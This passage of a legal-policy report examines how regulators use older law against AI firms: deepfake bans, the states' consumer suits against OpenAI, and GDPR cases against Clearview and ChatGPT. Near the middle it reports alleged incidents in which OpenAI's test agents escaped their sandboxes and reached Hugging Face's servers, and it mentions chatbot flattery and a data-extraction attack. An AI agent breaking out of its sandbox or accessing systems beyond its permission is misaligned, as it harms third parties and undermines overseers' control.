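Britain followed a similar order. Ofcom opened its case under the Online Safety Act, and within days the government brought forward a criminal offence of creating such deepfakes. In September Ofcom (2026) warned platforms that they had only weeks left to adopt measures against illegal intimate images. Before the scandal, the United States had already passed the Take It Down Act of 2025, which covers both real and faked intimate images. Lawmakers can therefore write new rules before the old ones fail, although in Europe it took a scandal for them to do so.

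Ofcom and the Commission both opened cases under the older laws within weeks of the scandal, but neither had announced a decision on Grok by the time the EU had negotiated, adopted and begun to apply a new ban.

### Was the AI Act late, or did it lack the right rule?

Perhaps the authorities used older laws only because the AI Act was still starting up, and they will switch to it once all of it applies. We can test this by supposing that the whole Act, as adopted in 2024, had applied on January 1, 2026, with fully staffed enforcers.

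The eight bans would still not have covered the images. Image generators aren't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The transparency rules would have required a label on a deepfake, which does little for the person in the picture. The best option would have been the requirement that developers of the most powerful models assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The Commission could have argued that mass production of sexual images was such a risk, but the argument would have been new and contestable, and the Commission would probably have opened a DSA case anyway.

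None of the five authorities in the Grok case had a clearly suitable AI-specific law to use, so the case mostly shows that a rule was missing, not that one came too late. Britain had no AI statute to wait for. California's SB 53 had applied since January 1, 2026, but it concerns catastrophes such as mass deaths, so it gave the attorney general no real alternative to the deepfake law.

Delay explains the reliance on older laws much better in the case of hiring software. The AI Act covers this software in detail, and authorities can't enforce those duties yet only because the EU has postponed them. If enforcers still rely on discrimination law and the GDPR for new hiring systems in 2029, the postponement will no longer explain that choice.

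Enforcers may never switch from the DSA to the AI Act for large platforms, even when both laws are fully in force. According to the recitals of the European Union's amendment to the AI Act, the DSA's risk assessments and audits are the "first point of entry" when AI is part of a very large platform, though the AI Office keeps its own powers to investigate. The recitals also state that officials may use information from a case under one law in a case under the other only if the company agrees. After ten months of investigating X under the DSA, the Commission would have a practical reason to finish that case instead of starting another under the AI Act. This preference for the older law came from legislators, who wrote it into the amendment.

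The Commission's first move after the ban began is consistent with this. On December 2 it asked Apple, Google and Meta how they were keeping nudification apps off their services, according to *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect* (Benton, 2026). The request probably rests on the DSA, because it concerns what large platforms do about other companies' apps, and the Commission had asked the Apple and Google app stores similar questions before the ban existed.

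The small nudification sites will be a better test of the delay explanation. The DSA's strictest duties don't apply to them, the new ban was written with them in mind, and in most cases a national authority will have to act. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular were still accessible in the EU on December 3. One day is too short to judge any enforcer, but if the same nine are still online in a year, the ban's start date will no longer explain why.

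## Consumer protection law and the states' suits against OpenAI

American state enforcers rarely have to wait for a consumer law to take effect, because their statutes have been in force for decades. They have more difficulty showing that the facts of a chatbot case fit the offence. The eight suits filed against OpenAI on October 14, 2026, are probably the most ambitious attempt so far to do so.

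### The two tests

State statutes differ in wording, but many courts read them in light of Section 5 of the FTC Act. Arizona's legislature lets judges use the FTC's interpretations as a guide, and Florida's tells judges to give those interpretations great weight. The federal tests are therefore the best place to start, even for a case in a county court.

Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is material and likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. If the company was addressing a particular group, such as children, the test is whether a reasonable member of that group is likely to be misled. The FTC generally treats claims about health and safety as material.

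Dickinson (2025), in *Consumer Rights and Algorithms*, finds that both American and EU law forbid sellers to deceive and require buyers to take some care to protect themselves. The buyers' duty matters for chatbots because companies usually warn users that the answers can be wrong.

An enforcer does not have to prove that anybody was hurt. Arizona law makes a deceptive practice unlawful even if it misled and harmed nobody. The enforcer can therefore bring a deception case early if the company told its customers something false or left out something important.

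In 1994, Congress wrote a three-part test for unfairness into the FTC Act. The injury must be substantial, consumers must have no reasonable way to avoid it, and benefits must not outweigh it. Lost money and damaged health count as injury, as does a small loss to many people. Speculative harm does not count, and emotional distress usually does not. A court weighing the benefits also considers the cost of making the product safer.

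A 1984 FTC decision about tractors shows that a company's conduct can be unfair without being deceptive. Some of International Harvester's gasoline tractors could spray hot fuel at a driver who opened the fuel cap, and the company had not warned owners properly. The FTC rejected the deception charge because the company had made no misleading claim about the danger. It found the failure to warn unfair because the fuel had burned people who had no way of knowing the risk.

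### Arizona's five groups of allegations

Some of the eight states also brought other kinds of claims, but Arizona relied entirely on consumer protection law, so its complaint is the best guide to how far that law extends. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* sorts Arizona's allegations into five groups. Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that large passages of the eight complaints are identical. Much of the evidence below therefore probably supports more than one state's case.

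#### False claims about safety

Arizona accuses OpenAI of deceiving people about ChatGPT's safety, its suitability for teenagers, the amount of human oversight and its app store age ratings.

The statements are easy to prove because OpenAI published them. Florida's earlier complaint opens with a screenshot of OpenAI's page for parents, which described ChatGPT as "Built with safety in mind." The state responded, "Not so," according to Route Fifty's *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* (2026). Materiality should not be difficult to prove either, since parents care whether a product is safe for their children.

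The dispute will be over whether the statements were misleading. "Built with safety in mind" describes an intention, and a judge might dismiss it as ordinary sales talk. In response, the states cite chat logs, whistleblowers' accounts, safeguards that users could easily get around, and an unfulfilled pledge to devote more of OpenAI's computing power to safety research.

The age ratings seem to give the state a stronger claim than the slogan does. Apple bases its ratings largely on developers' answers to a questionnaire, so the state can compare OpenAI's answers with what teenagers' chats contained.

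#### Hidden design tricks

The next claims concern omissions. Arizona alleges that OpenAI hid its use of "dark patterns," designs that push people into choices they would not otherwise make. The examples are designing the chatbot to imitate human feelings and to flatter users, both of which can make people dependent on it. Arizona also says that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents or friends, according to WDBO's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026).

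The omitted fact is that the chatbot's warmth serves to keep people using it. A teenager who thinks of the chatbot as a friend could reasonably be misled about that, and a parent who learned it might choose differently. But for omissions, Arizona's statute also requires the state to show that the company intended others to rely on the concealment, which usually takes internal documents.

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to one of its models because the model had become too flattering, and it published an explanation. This is good evidence for the states that the company knew about the problem, but it also helps OpenAI rebut claims that it hid the problem, at least after that date.

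Dickinson distinguishes deceiving consumers from persuading them too well, and points out that traditional consumer law covers only deception. Newer rules on dark patterns go further. Arizona's complaint is at least partly about a product that is too persuasive, but the state has to present the problem as a failure to disclose.

#### A dangerous product without enough age checks or testing

Here the theory changes to unfairness. Arizona alleges that OpenAI designed a dangerous and addictive product without adequate age verification or testing.

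Substantial injury is the easiest part to prove. Florida's complaint relies on the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, and on the alleged use of the chatbot by the man accused of the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. The state still has to link these injuries to the missing safeguards, and OpenAI will probably answer that the users were in crisis before they used ChatGPT.

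Whether consumers could have avoided the injury depends on who they were. An adult can stop using a chatbot, but a distressed child may not be able to, and parents can't prevent conversations they don't know about. OpenAI can point to its parental controls and to ChatGPT for Teens, a version with stricter protections introduced in August 2026. These measures help its defense much more for recent injuries than for older ones.

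OpenAI says that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information or practical tasks, and that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on it on average. The average is a poor guide to the users in these cases, because if one teenager in a hundred spent five hours a day talking to the chatbot, that would raise the average by only three minutes.

This part may depend on what the judge weighs. If the judge weighs all the good ChatGPT does against all the harm, OpenAI is in a strong position. But Arizona objects to the lack of age checks and testing, so the fairer comparison is between ChatGPT as sold and ChatGPT with those safeguards. OpenAI would then have to show that the safeguards would burden users more than they protect them, for example because adults would have to prove their age.

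#### Unlicensed advice

Arizona also calls it unfair to offer medical, legal and accounting advice that is "unlicensed, unverified, and often inaccurate." Dangerous medical advice could injure people physically, and poor tax advice could injure them financially. A $50 tax mistake is trivial for one person, but the total injury is substantial if a million people make it.

This is probably the weakest of the unfairness claims. ChatGPT tells users to check important information, and many people who ask a chatbot about a rash or a lease would not otherwise have asked anyone.

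The word "unlicensed" supports a claim of unfairness less than it seems to, because under the federal test a court may treat an established public policy, such as the licensing of doctors, as evidence of unfairness but not as the main basis for finding it. Pennsylvania relied on licensing more directly when it sued Character.AI under the state's medical licensing law.

#### Escapes from testing

The last group is the furthest from ordinary consumer law. Arizona alleges that OpenAI failed to secure its sandboxes, the closed environments where developers test AI agents, and hid the resulting hacking incidents from consumers. In one incident in July 2026, OpenAI's agents gained access to the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

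Arizona has good reason to plead this as deception rather than unfairness. Deception, unlike unfairness, doesn't require consumer injury, and there may be none here because the victim was another company. But the state must show that the silence mattered to consumers. A parent choosing a homework helper might not care how OpenAI tests a different product, but a small business about to give an OpenAI agent access to its accounts would care a great deal. Arizona's case is much stronger for customers like that business.

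The incidents can also serve as evidence for the claims about safety and human oversight. If OpenAI told customers that people supervise its systems closely, an agent's escape from a test is a reason to doubt that statement. Using the escape as evidence seems more promising than treating it as a separate offence.

### What the other states added

Several states combined the consumer claims with other claims. The table covers the four complaints whose differences are best documented, with Florida's June 2026 suit for comparison.

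| State | Claims or features beyond unfair and deceptive practices |
|---|---|
| Arizona | None |
| Arkansas | Children's and teenagers' privacy statute; negligence, public nuisance and defective design |
| Iowa | Separate count on the testing of autonomous agents; higher penalties for harm to older people |
| Montana | General consumer privacy statute, including its rules on minors |
| Florida | Negligence, product liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance |

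Each added claim lets a state avoid an element that is hard to prove. Negligence and defective design are common-law claims, developed by judges rather than enacted by legislators. They require an injury but no misleading statement. A privacy claim requires neither. Arkansas can win its privacy count by proving that OpenAI collected children's data in ways the statute bans or kept it too long, even if every advertisement was true and no child was injured.

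Arkansas's privacy statute took effect on July 1, 2026, so the state's claim under it can cover only about three and a half months of conduct before the complaint. The state needs its consumer protection statute for earlier conduct.

Montana's privacy law may be the best fit for any of the complaints about dependence. It restricts design features that significantly extend a minor's use of an online service, unless the minor consents or, for a younger child, a parent does. Under that rule, the state can object to an overly engaging chatbot without having to claim that the company concealed something. The rule counts as older law because it would apply equally to a video app with no AI.

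None of the counts described by Zweifel-Keegan or by Bernard and Hendrix rests on an AI-specific law. Zweifel-Keegan observes that the states' concerns largely match what their legislatures had been debating over the past year. The attorneys general therefore seem to be using general statutes to pursue goals that legislators were still discussing, which looks more like impatience than a preference for old law.

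### Why the states filed separately

The eight offices share lawyers and announced their suits together, but each sued in its own state's courts. Zweifel-Keegan explains that they want to try the cases before local juries instead of negotiating a joint settlement. Each complaint also has to follow its own state's consumer statute, and a single case would have made it harder to use provisions such as Iowa's higher penalties or Montana's privacy rules.

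Separate suits give the states more chances to win. With Florida's included, nine state courts will consider much the same evidence, and OpenAI must defend itself in all of them. But the courts may disagree. If an Idaho judge treats "safe" as sales talk and a Nebraska jury treats it as a lie, companies will know little more than they do now about what they may say.

The suits also involve fewer states than earlier actions against technology companies, and only one of the eight attorneys general, Arizona's Kris Mayes, is a Democrat. But according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), an article from the technology newsletter Platformer, 42 states, led by New York, are investigating OpenAI over product safety and privacy.

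### OpenAI's reply and the state of the cases

OpenAI says it has built age-specific protections that many other AI products lack, including parental controls and reminders to take a break. It says that "no system can be perfect" but that it will keep working with experts on more safeguards. It also wants rules for the whole industry and "not just one company."

OpenAI's protections are relevant to the unfairness claims but are a weaker defense against the deception claims, because a company that improves a product may still have misdescribed it earlier. The remark that no system is perfect could even help the states if they find advertising that suggested otherwise.

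Platformer expects OpenAI to argue that the First Amendment protects ChatGPT's answers as speech. The US Constitution doesn't protect misleading advertising, so a case about OpenAI's own statements to parents should survive that argument. A claim that ChatGPT's advice or personality is itself unfair is much more vulnerable, because a court order would then restrict what the chatbot may tell people. It therefore makes sense that the states centered their complaints on deception, even though the injuries made the news.

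By early December 2026 the eight cases were less than two months old, and no court appears to have ruled in any of them on whether consumer law covers the conduct. Private plaintiffs are also suing. The blog post *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026) gives an unofficial count of around 80 injury and state lawsuits against the company. That count may be unreliable, because the post lists Pennsylvania among the states suing OpenAI but links to a complaint against Character.AI.

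The Character.AI investigations show how long these cases take. Several states began investigating the company after a 2024 lawsuit over a child's suicide, and they identified possible consumer protection and privacy violations. The company then went bankrupt. On the same day as the OpenAI suits, 40 attorneys general filed a notice in the bankruptcy court, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). They asked for protections in any sale of the business or its data, which includes users' private conversations about their mental health. They worry that a buyer could reverse the limits on minors that the company had adopted voluntarily.

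### Florida's request to stop new models

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026. Only four of the ten counts in its complaint allege unfair or deceptive practices, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*, and the other six include negligence and product liability. On September 28 the state asked the court to halt ChatGPT's development while the case is pending. Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) lists the request as still under deliberation.

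Arkansas wants a similar order at the end of its case. Stan (2026) reports in *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* that the state has asked the court to halt tests of OpenAI's most advanced models until outside monitors have checked that its safeguards are effective. The order would also ban self-improving models until the company could show that their behavior would match human values.

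These requests go well beyond the injuries in the complaints. Courts generally try to fit an order to the wrong the plaintiff has proved. If OpenAI misled parents about ChatGPT, a judge would naturally order it to correct its advertising, add age checks or both. The judge would need a further reason to stop the company from training a model that no Arkansan has used. The escapes from testing may be the states' best argument for doing so, which would explain why they included so much about hacking in complaints about children and chatbots.

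### The federal demands

On October 14, the day of the state suits, the FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, according to an Axios report cited by Zweifel-Keegan. Each demand was more than 50 pages long and asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies.

A demand is not an accusation, and the FTC may never bring a case. Still, the mixture of documents suggests a familiar plan, in which staff compare the marketing with the incident records to check whether the companies' claims about security were true. That would be a deception case under Section 5, and the FTC would not have to show that an escaped agent hurt a consumer.

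### The Texas settlement with Pieces Technologies

A simpler AI deception case involved Pieces Technologies, a much smaller company based in Dallas. It sold hospitals a generative AI product that summarized patients' conditions and drafted notes for staff. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, claiming in effect that the software almost never made up something dangerous. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general announced a settlement and said the figures were likely inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals.

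The facts fit the test closely. The statement was precise, hospitals had reason to believe it, and error rates matter to anyone who buys medical software. The claim was also very hard to support. To show with 95% confidence that severe errors occur less than once in 100,000 outputs, a company would have to check about 300,000 outputs and find no severe errors.

Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty. It agreed for five years to explain how it defines and calculates any accuracy figures it advertises, or to have an independent auditor assess them. The state didn't have to identify an injured patient or explain how the model worked. But no judge ruled on the state's theory, and the case offers little help with a company that advertises no numbers, because a claim that a product is "safe" is vaguer than an error rate and so harder to litigate.

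### Dangers that have hurt no consumer

A developer could train a powerful model for its own research, sell it to nobody, publish nothing about it, and secure it so poorly that criminals might steal it and use it to attack hospitals. Many people would want an enforcer to step in, but the enforcer would have no statement to challenge under the deception test, no customer who relied on one, and no injury yet under the unfairness test.

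Under the federal wording, a practice can be unfair if it is "likely to cause" injury, but how likely the injury has to be is disputed. In a case about LabMD, a medical testing company that had exposed patients' data, the FTC argued that a significant risk was enough. The federal appeals court in Atlanta disagreed in a preliminary ruling in 2016, saying it did not read "likely" to include something with a low likelihood. On that reading, a practice that creates a 5% chance of catastrophe is not unfair, though that chance could be a very good reason to act. Iowa's definition of unfairness is narrower still, because it covers a practice that causes substantial injury and omits the words "likely to cause."

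An enforcer can sometimes get around this by finding a broken promise. Developers publish safety policies and describe their testing, and a company that breaks such a promise may have deceived the customers who read it. This is why the states cite the pledge of computing power in their complaints, though it would otherwise have little to do with a consumer statute. But under this approach, a developer that promises nothing about safety is harder to sue than one that promises a lot and falls short.

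A lawsuit by nonprofits will also test how far consumer protection law reaches. On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The groups rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

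Unlike enforcers, the nonprofits can sue under California's Unfair Competition Law only if they lost money or property because of the practice they challenge. The state's supreme court eased this requirement for organizations in 2023, when it held that a group can meet it by spending resources to respond to a threat to its existing mission, as long as the spending is separate from the lawsuit. Public Citizen may well meet that standard.

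Proving unfairness will be harder. California's courts have not agreed on a test for consumer cases, and some use the three federal elements, which would again raise the question of how likely the injury must be. The leaders' warnings are useful evidence that the danger is real, but they also make it difficult to accuse the companies of hiding it. California's attorney general could bring the same claim without showing any lost money, but would still have to persuade a judge that creating a danger that has not yet harmed anyone is an unfair business practice.

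## Data protection law from Clearview to ChatGPT

European data protection authorities can act against a company without proving that anyone was injured or deceived. Under the GDPR, a company that collects or uses information about people needs a lawful reason and must be able to show that it has one. Developers train large AI models on text and images full of such information, so the GDPR covers much of their work before they sell anything.

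### What the GDPR requires

Personal data means any information about a living person who could be identified, either directly or by combining the information with other facts. A photograph, a phone number and a chat log linked to an account all count, even if the person posted them publicly. Processing means almost anything a company does with the data, including collecting and storing it.

The GDPR requires a company to have one of six legal bases for processing personal data, and most of them suit web scraping badly. A company can't ask billions of people for consent, and it has no contract with people who never signed up. That usually leaves "legitimate interests". To rely on it, the company must have a genuine and lawful interest, it must need the data to pursue that interest, and people's rights must not outweigh it.

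The company must also be able to demonstrate that it complies, whereas in the Arizona case the state must prove that OpenAI's statements were misleading. A data protection authority can ask a company for its written assessment of legitimate interests, and a company that never made one will struggle to show compliance, whatever the assessment would have concluded. Only a person who sues for compensation has to show damage, as the EU's Court of Justice held in 2023.

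Data protection law separately requires personal data to be accurate. A company must take every reasonable step to correct or delete data that are wrong, given what it uses them for.

Biometric data, such as measurements of a face that can identify somebody, get extra protection. According to Vlačihová's *60 miliard tváří*, a photograph becomes biometric data only when software extracts those measurements. The law forbids processing them to identify people unless one of ten exceptions applies, such as explicit consent.

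The GDPR also reaches companies outside the EU if they offer goods or services to people there or monitor their behavior.

### Clearview AI's face database

Clearview AI, a New York company, runs software that searches the public internet for pictures of faces. It converts each face into a list of numbers and stores the list with the picture and its source. A customer, usually a police force, uploads a photograph and receives similar faces with links to the pages where they appeared. Few people had heard of the company until the New York Times described it in January 2020.

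In May 2021, four campaign groups filed similar complaints against Clearview AI with five authorities. According to Privacy International's *Challenge against Clearview AI in Europe*, they argued that the company had no consent, that its commercial interest could not justify mass collection, and that posting a picture does not make a person's biometric data public. They also objected that Clearview told nobody and used the pictures for a purpose the people in them never intended. France's CNIL agreed that people who post pictures don't reasonably expect a company to build a police search tool from them.

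| Country | Decision | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | February 2022 | €20 million |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7.55 million |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million, and €5.2 million in 2023 for ignoring the order |
| Austria | May 2023 | None, but the authority found the processing unlawful |
| Netherlands | May 2024 | €30.5 million |

The EU penalties add up to €95.7 million. The authorities had little difficulty establishing the violations. According to the Library of Congress' *Face-Recognition Company Clearview AI Fined for Violating EU’s General Data Protection Regulation* (2024), the Dutch authority found that processing personal data was central to Clearview's service and that the company's business interest was not legitimate under the GDPR. It also fined Clearview for failing to answer two people who had asked what data it held about them.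 The authority did not have to prove that a search had led to a wrongful arrest.

Clearview mainly argues that the GDPR does not apply to it because it has no office or customers in the EU. Its former chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, added that nobody can tell from a public photograph whether a person is a French citizen, so the company could not delete French residents' data. That is a practical difficulty but a poor legal defense, because the GDPR protects people in the EU whatever their citizenship.

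#### The fight over jurisdiction in Britain

Clearview appealed only in Britain, where it initially won. In October 2023 a tribunal cancelled the fine because Clearview's clients were foreign police and security bodies. The tribunal held that Clearview's work for foreign states fell within the GDPR's exclusion for activities outside the scope of EU law.

The Upper Tribunal reversed this in October 2025. According to its official summary, *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025), the exclusion covers only activities that EU member states have kept under their own control. A private company doesn't qualify by selling to a foreign government. The judges also read "monitoring" broadly. Automatically collecting and sorting data can be monitoring even if no human watches anybody, as long as somebody might later use the data to profile a person. The law also covers a company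 if its processing relates to its customers' monitoring.

On this reading, a company outside face recognition could also be monitoring people in Britain if it compiles a large searchable dataset about them, even if it doesn't mean to watch anyone in particular. An ordinary language model would be a harder case because it isn't built for looking people up.

Clearview took the case to the Court of Appeal, which heard it from October 19 to 21, 2026. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) describes three disputed points: whether Clearview itself monitors people in Britain, whether its processing relates to its clients' monitoring, and whether serving foreign states exempts it. This account comes from the written argument of Privacy International, which supports the regulator, so it may not present Clearview's position fairly. Clearview also argues that an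 order to delete its data could end its business, according to *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026).

The court had apparently not ruled by early December. If Clearview loses, the case goes back to the first tribunal, which would consider for the first time whether the company broke the law, more than four years after the fine.

#### Collecting the money

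Clearview had paid nothing toward its EU fines by April 2025, according to *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025), a joint investigation by Solomon and the Italian newsroom IrpiMedia. The privacy group noyb wrote in October 2025 that the company was still ignoring the authorities. No later payment appears to be on record.

European regulators have had trouble collecting their fines because Clearview has no European assets to seize and no treaty obliges American courts to collect a European administrative fine. Greece tried to deliver its decision through its consulate in New York, but nobody from the company came to receive it. Italy's state lawyers suggested hiring an American law firm. A Greek official told Solomon, "We don't expect to get the payment," and said the authority had chosen the maximum fine for its symbolic weight.

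Clearview claimed to have more than 3 billion pictures in 2021 and more than 60 billion by October 2025, so the fines did not stop the collection. They may have limited the market, since Clearview says it has no EU customers and the Dutch authority has warned Dutch organizations that using the tool could bring heavy penalties. Enforcers can reach local customers much more easily than a supplier in New York, and Sweden had already fined its own police in 2021 for using the tool.

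Some regulators and campaigners are now pursuing Clearview's managers as well as the company. The Dutch authority has investigated whether its directors are personally liable. The privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria, where some data protection breaches are crimes, in the hope that executives would face arrest if they traveled to Europe.

The AI Act may not be a better tool against Clearview than the GDPR, even though one of its eight original bans describes the company almost exactly. That ban covers AI systems that build face recognition databases by scraping pictures indiscriminately. But the Act mostly covers systems that companies sell or use in the EU, or whose results somebody uses there. It may not cover a supplier with no European customers, whereas the GDPR's monitoring rule can still apply if the people in the pictures are in the EU. Even if an authority could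 use the new ban, it would have the same trouble collecting the fine.

### Italy's case against ChatGPT

OpenAI, unlike Clearview, wanted to do business in Europe, so Italy's Garante had leverage over it. On March 20, 2023, a fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. It also exposed some payment details of 1.2% of the paying subscribers active during a nine-hour window, according to Clifford Chance (2023). Ten days later the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy.

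The leak prompted the order, but most of the Garante's objections concerned other matters. OpenAI had not told people that it was collecting their data and appeared to have no legal basis for training on it. ChatGPT's answers were sometimes wrong, so it was processing inaccurate personal data. The service also had no age checks, which exposed children to answers "absolutely inappropriate to their age and awareness," according to CR-online's *Stop to ChatGPT by the Italian SA*.

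OpenAI blocked access from Italy. On April 11 the Garante offered to suspend its order if the company met a list of conditions, most of them by April 30. Mondaq lists the main ones:

- Publish an explanation of how and why it used personal data for training, addressed to non-users as well as users.
- Let anybody object to the use of their data, or ask OpenAI to correct or delete it.
- Rely on consent or legitimate interests for training, and not on a contract with the user.
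- Ask users their age.

OpenAI also had to run an information campaign in the Italian media. ChatGPT returned at the end of April. The emergency order led OpenAI to change the product within a month, before anybody had ruled on whether the company broke the law.

#### The fine of December 2024

On December 20, 2024, the Garante announced that it had fined OpenAI €15 million in a decision dated November 2. It accused the company of not reporting the leak to the authority, training without an identified legal basis, explaining its data use poorly, lacking age checks, and not carrying out the information campaign. It also ordered a new six-month campaign.

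OpenAI defended its legal basis for processing data by pointing to its legitimate interests, a written assessment, and the ways it had given people to opt out (Chiara, 2025). But ChatGPT had been public since November 30, 2022, and the Garante's charge rested partly on the duty to be able to demonstrate compliance. A company may have a good reason for processing data and still be in breach because it did not work out that reason in time.

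#### The Rome court's judgment

On March 18, 2026, the Court of Rome annulled the Garante's whole decision against OpenAI without considering whether the company had broken the GDPR. It considered only the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal, that the Garante had no power to impose the fine.

Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the authority in the country where a company has its main European office leads cases about data the company processes across the EU. A company with no such office has no lead authority, so every national authority may act against it. OpenAI had no such office when ChatGPT appeared.

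OpenAI set up an Irish subsidiary on March 24, 2023, four days after the leak. Ireland's authority recognized it as the company's European establishment on February 15, 2024, twenty days after the Garante had formally opened its penalty proceedings. The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches completed before that date, and sent Ireland only the files on continuing breaches.

The court rejected the distinction. It relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which says that a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless there is already a final decision. The court reasoned that a judge would have to examine the merits to decide which breaches were over, before knowing which authority could bring the case. According to PPC Land, the other authorities investigating OpenAI had already sent their files to Ireland.

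In *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish authority to take up the allegations. The Court of Rome split the legal costs between the parties because the issue was new. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports that the only fine against generative AI did not survive, but it omits the Garante's fine against Luka, the maker of Replika.

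Clearview has no European office, so any national authority in Europe can fine it, but none can collect the money. OpenAI has an Irish office, so a fine against it can be collected, but the Irish regulator generally decides whether to impose one.

Ireland's data protection authority collects its fines slowly. By September 2026 it had imposed about €4.5 billion in fines and received barely €20 million, less than half a percent, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). Companies don't have to pay until an Irish court confirms the fine, and they appeal the large ones, so the authority may still collect much of the money. But an Irish fine against OpenAI probably wouldn't be paid for years.

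### When a trained model itself contains personal data

A language model is a very large set of numbers with no separate file about any particular person, but it memorizes some of its training text. In 2023 a team led by Milad Nasr spent about $200 on queries and got ChatGPT to reproduce more than 10,000 passages of that text, some with people's contact details. The GDPR applies to the model itself only if the model contains personal data, and then it applies to everyone who stores or runs a copy. Otherwise it covers only the training and the conversations.

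Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that language models store no personal data, because they hold only fragments of words and the statistical relations between them. Ireland's authority asked the European Data Protection Board for a common position, and the Board adopted Opinion 28/2024 on December 17, 2024, three days before Italy announced its fine.

The Board concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. A developer that wants to treat it as anonymous has to show that the model is very unlikely to reveal training data about individuals, either when somebody tries to extract it or in response to ordinary queries. The test covers all the means that the developer or anybody else could reasonably be expected to use to obtain the data. Authorities should look at how the developer chose and filtered the training data and how well the model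 resists known extraction attacks.

The Board also considered models that a developer trained unlawfully. If personal data remain in the model, a second company that deploys it should check how the developer obtained them. If the developer has made the model truly anonymous, the earlier breach does not make its later use unlawful. The Board mentioned that in serious cases authorities could order the deletion of the training data or the model. Such an order would be far more drastic than a fine, but no European authority appears to have issued one against a large language model.

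Such an opinion guides authorities without settling any particular case, and courts and regulators reached no single answer over the next two years. In May 2025 a German appeals court in Cologne refused, in urgent proceedings, to stop Meta from training AI on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts, and accepted that Meta could rely on legitimate interests. In July 2025 the CNIL published guidance advising developers to test whether people can extract personal data from their models and to document the result. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case unrelated to AI, that the same data can be personal for one holder but not for another who has no realistic way of identifying anybody. Developers could cite this ruling to argue that a company running somebody else's model holds no personal data.

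In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to state that legitimate interests can be a legal basis for AI development. This is separate from the AI Act amendment that took effect in July 2026, and ADVANT Nctm still treated the proposal's outcome as open in June 2026. Canadian regulators, by contrast, found in May 2026 that OpenAI had collected personal data for ChatGPT without valid consent from the start, PPC Land reports. PPC Land also cites an analysis of 19 regulatory guidelines and actions that found deep disagreement among authorities about the legal basis for training AI models.

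### Which harms fit

The GDPR fits the collection of data best, and what a chatbot does with them less well.

In March 2025 the privacy group noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, whom ChatGPT had falsely described as convicted of murdering two of his sons. The story included his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children. Because the statement was false and about an identifiable man, an enforcer could challenge it as inaccurate personal data without proving that anybody believed it.

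Even a claim about accuracy faces difficulties. OpenAI needs to take only reasonable steps to keep personal data accurate, and it will say that it warns users about mistakes. A task force of EU data protection authorities wrote in May 2024 that such warnings help with transparency but are not enough to meet the duty of accuracy. OpenAI had told an earlier complainant that it could not correct a wrong date of birth because a model has no single entry to edit, and that it could only filter answers about the person. The Garante raised inaccuracy in its 2023 order, but none of the five breaches in its fine was about accuracy, so even a ruling on the merits by the Rome court might not have tested this claim.

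Data protection law mostly doesn't cover dangerous advice. Suppose a chatbot tells a diabetic user to take ten times the right dose of insulin. The conversation contains health data, so an authority could ask what legal basis the company has for keeping it. The authority might well win that case, but the company could then store the conversation lawfully and still give the same advice, because the wrong dose is a false statement about medicine, not about a person. The result would differ if the chatbot had used a wrong weight from the user's medical record, because the error would then be in the personal data.

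Data protection law is even less suited to cyberattacks. If an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers and copies patient files, the hospital has to report the breach, normally within 72 hours, and may be fined if its security was poor. The agent's developer might be liable for processing the files without a legal basis, if an authority could show that the developer decided how and why they were processed. If the agent shut down the hospital's power supply without touching any files, the GDPR would be of almost no use to enforcers.

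The Garante demanded age checks from OpenAI under the GDPR's rules on children's consent and on designing services to protect data. These checks would also keep some children away from harmful conversations. An authority can thus reduce a harm that it has no power to punish directly, as long as the same measure protects data.

### Are regulators stretching privacy law?

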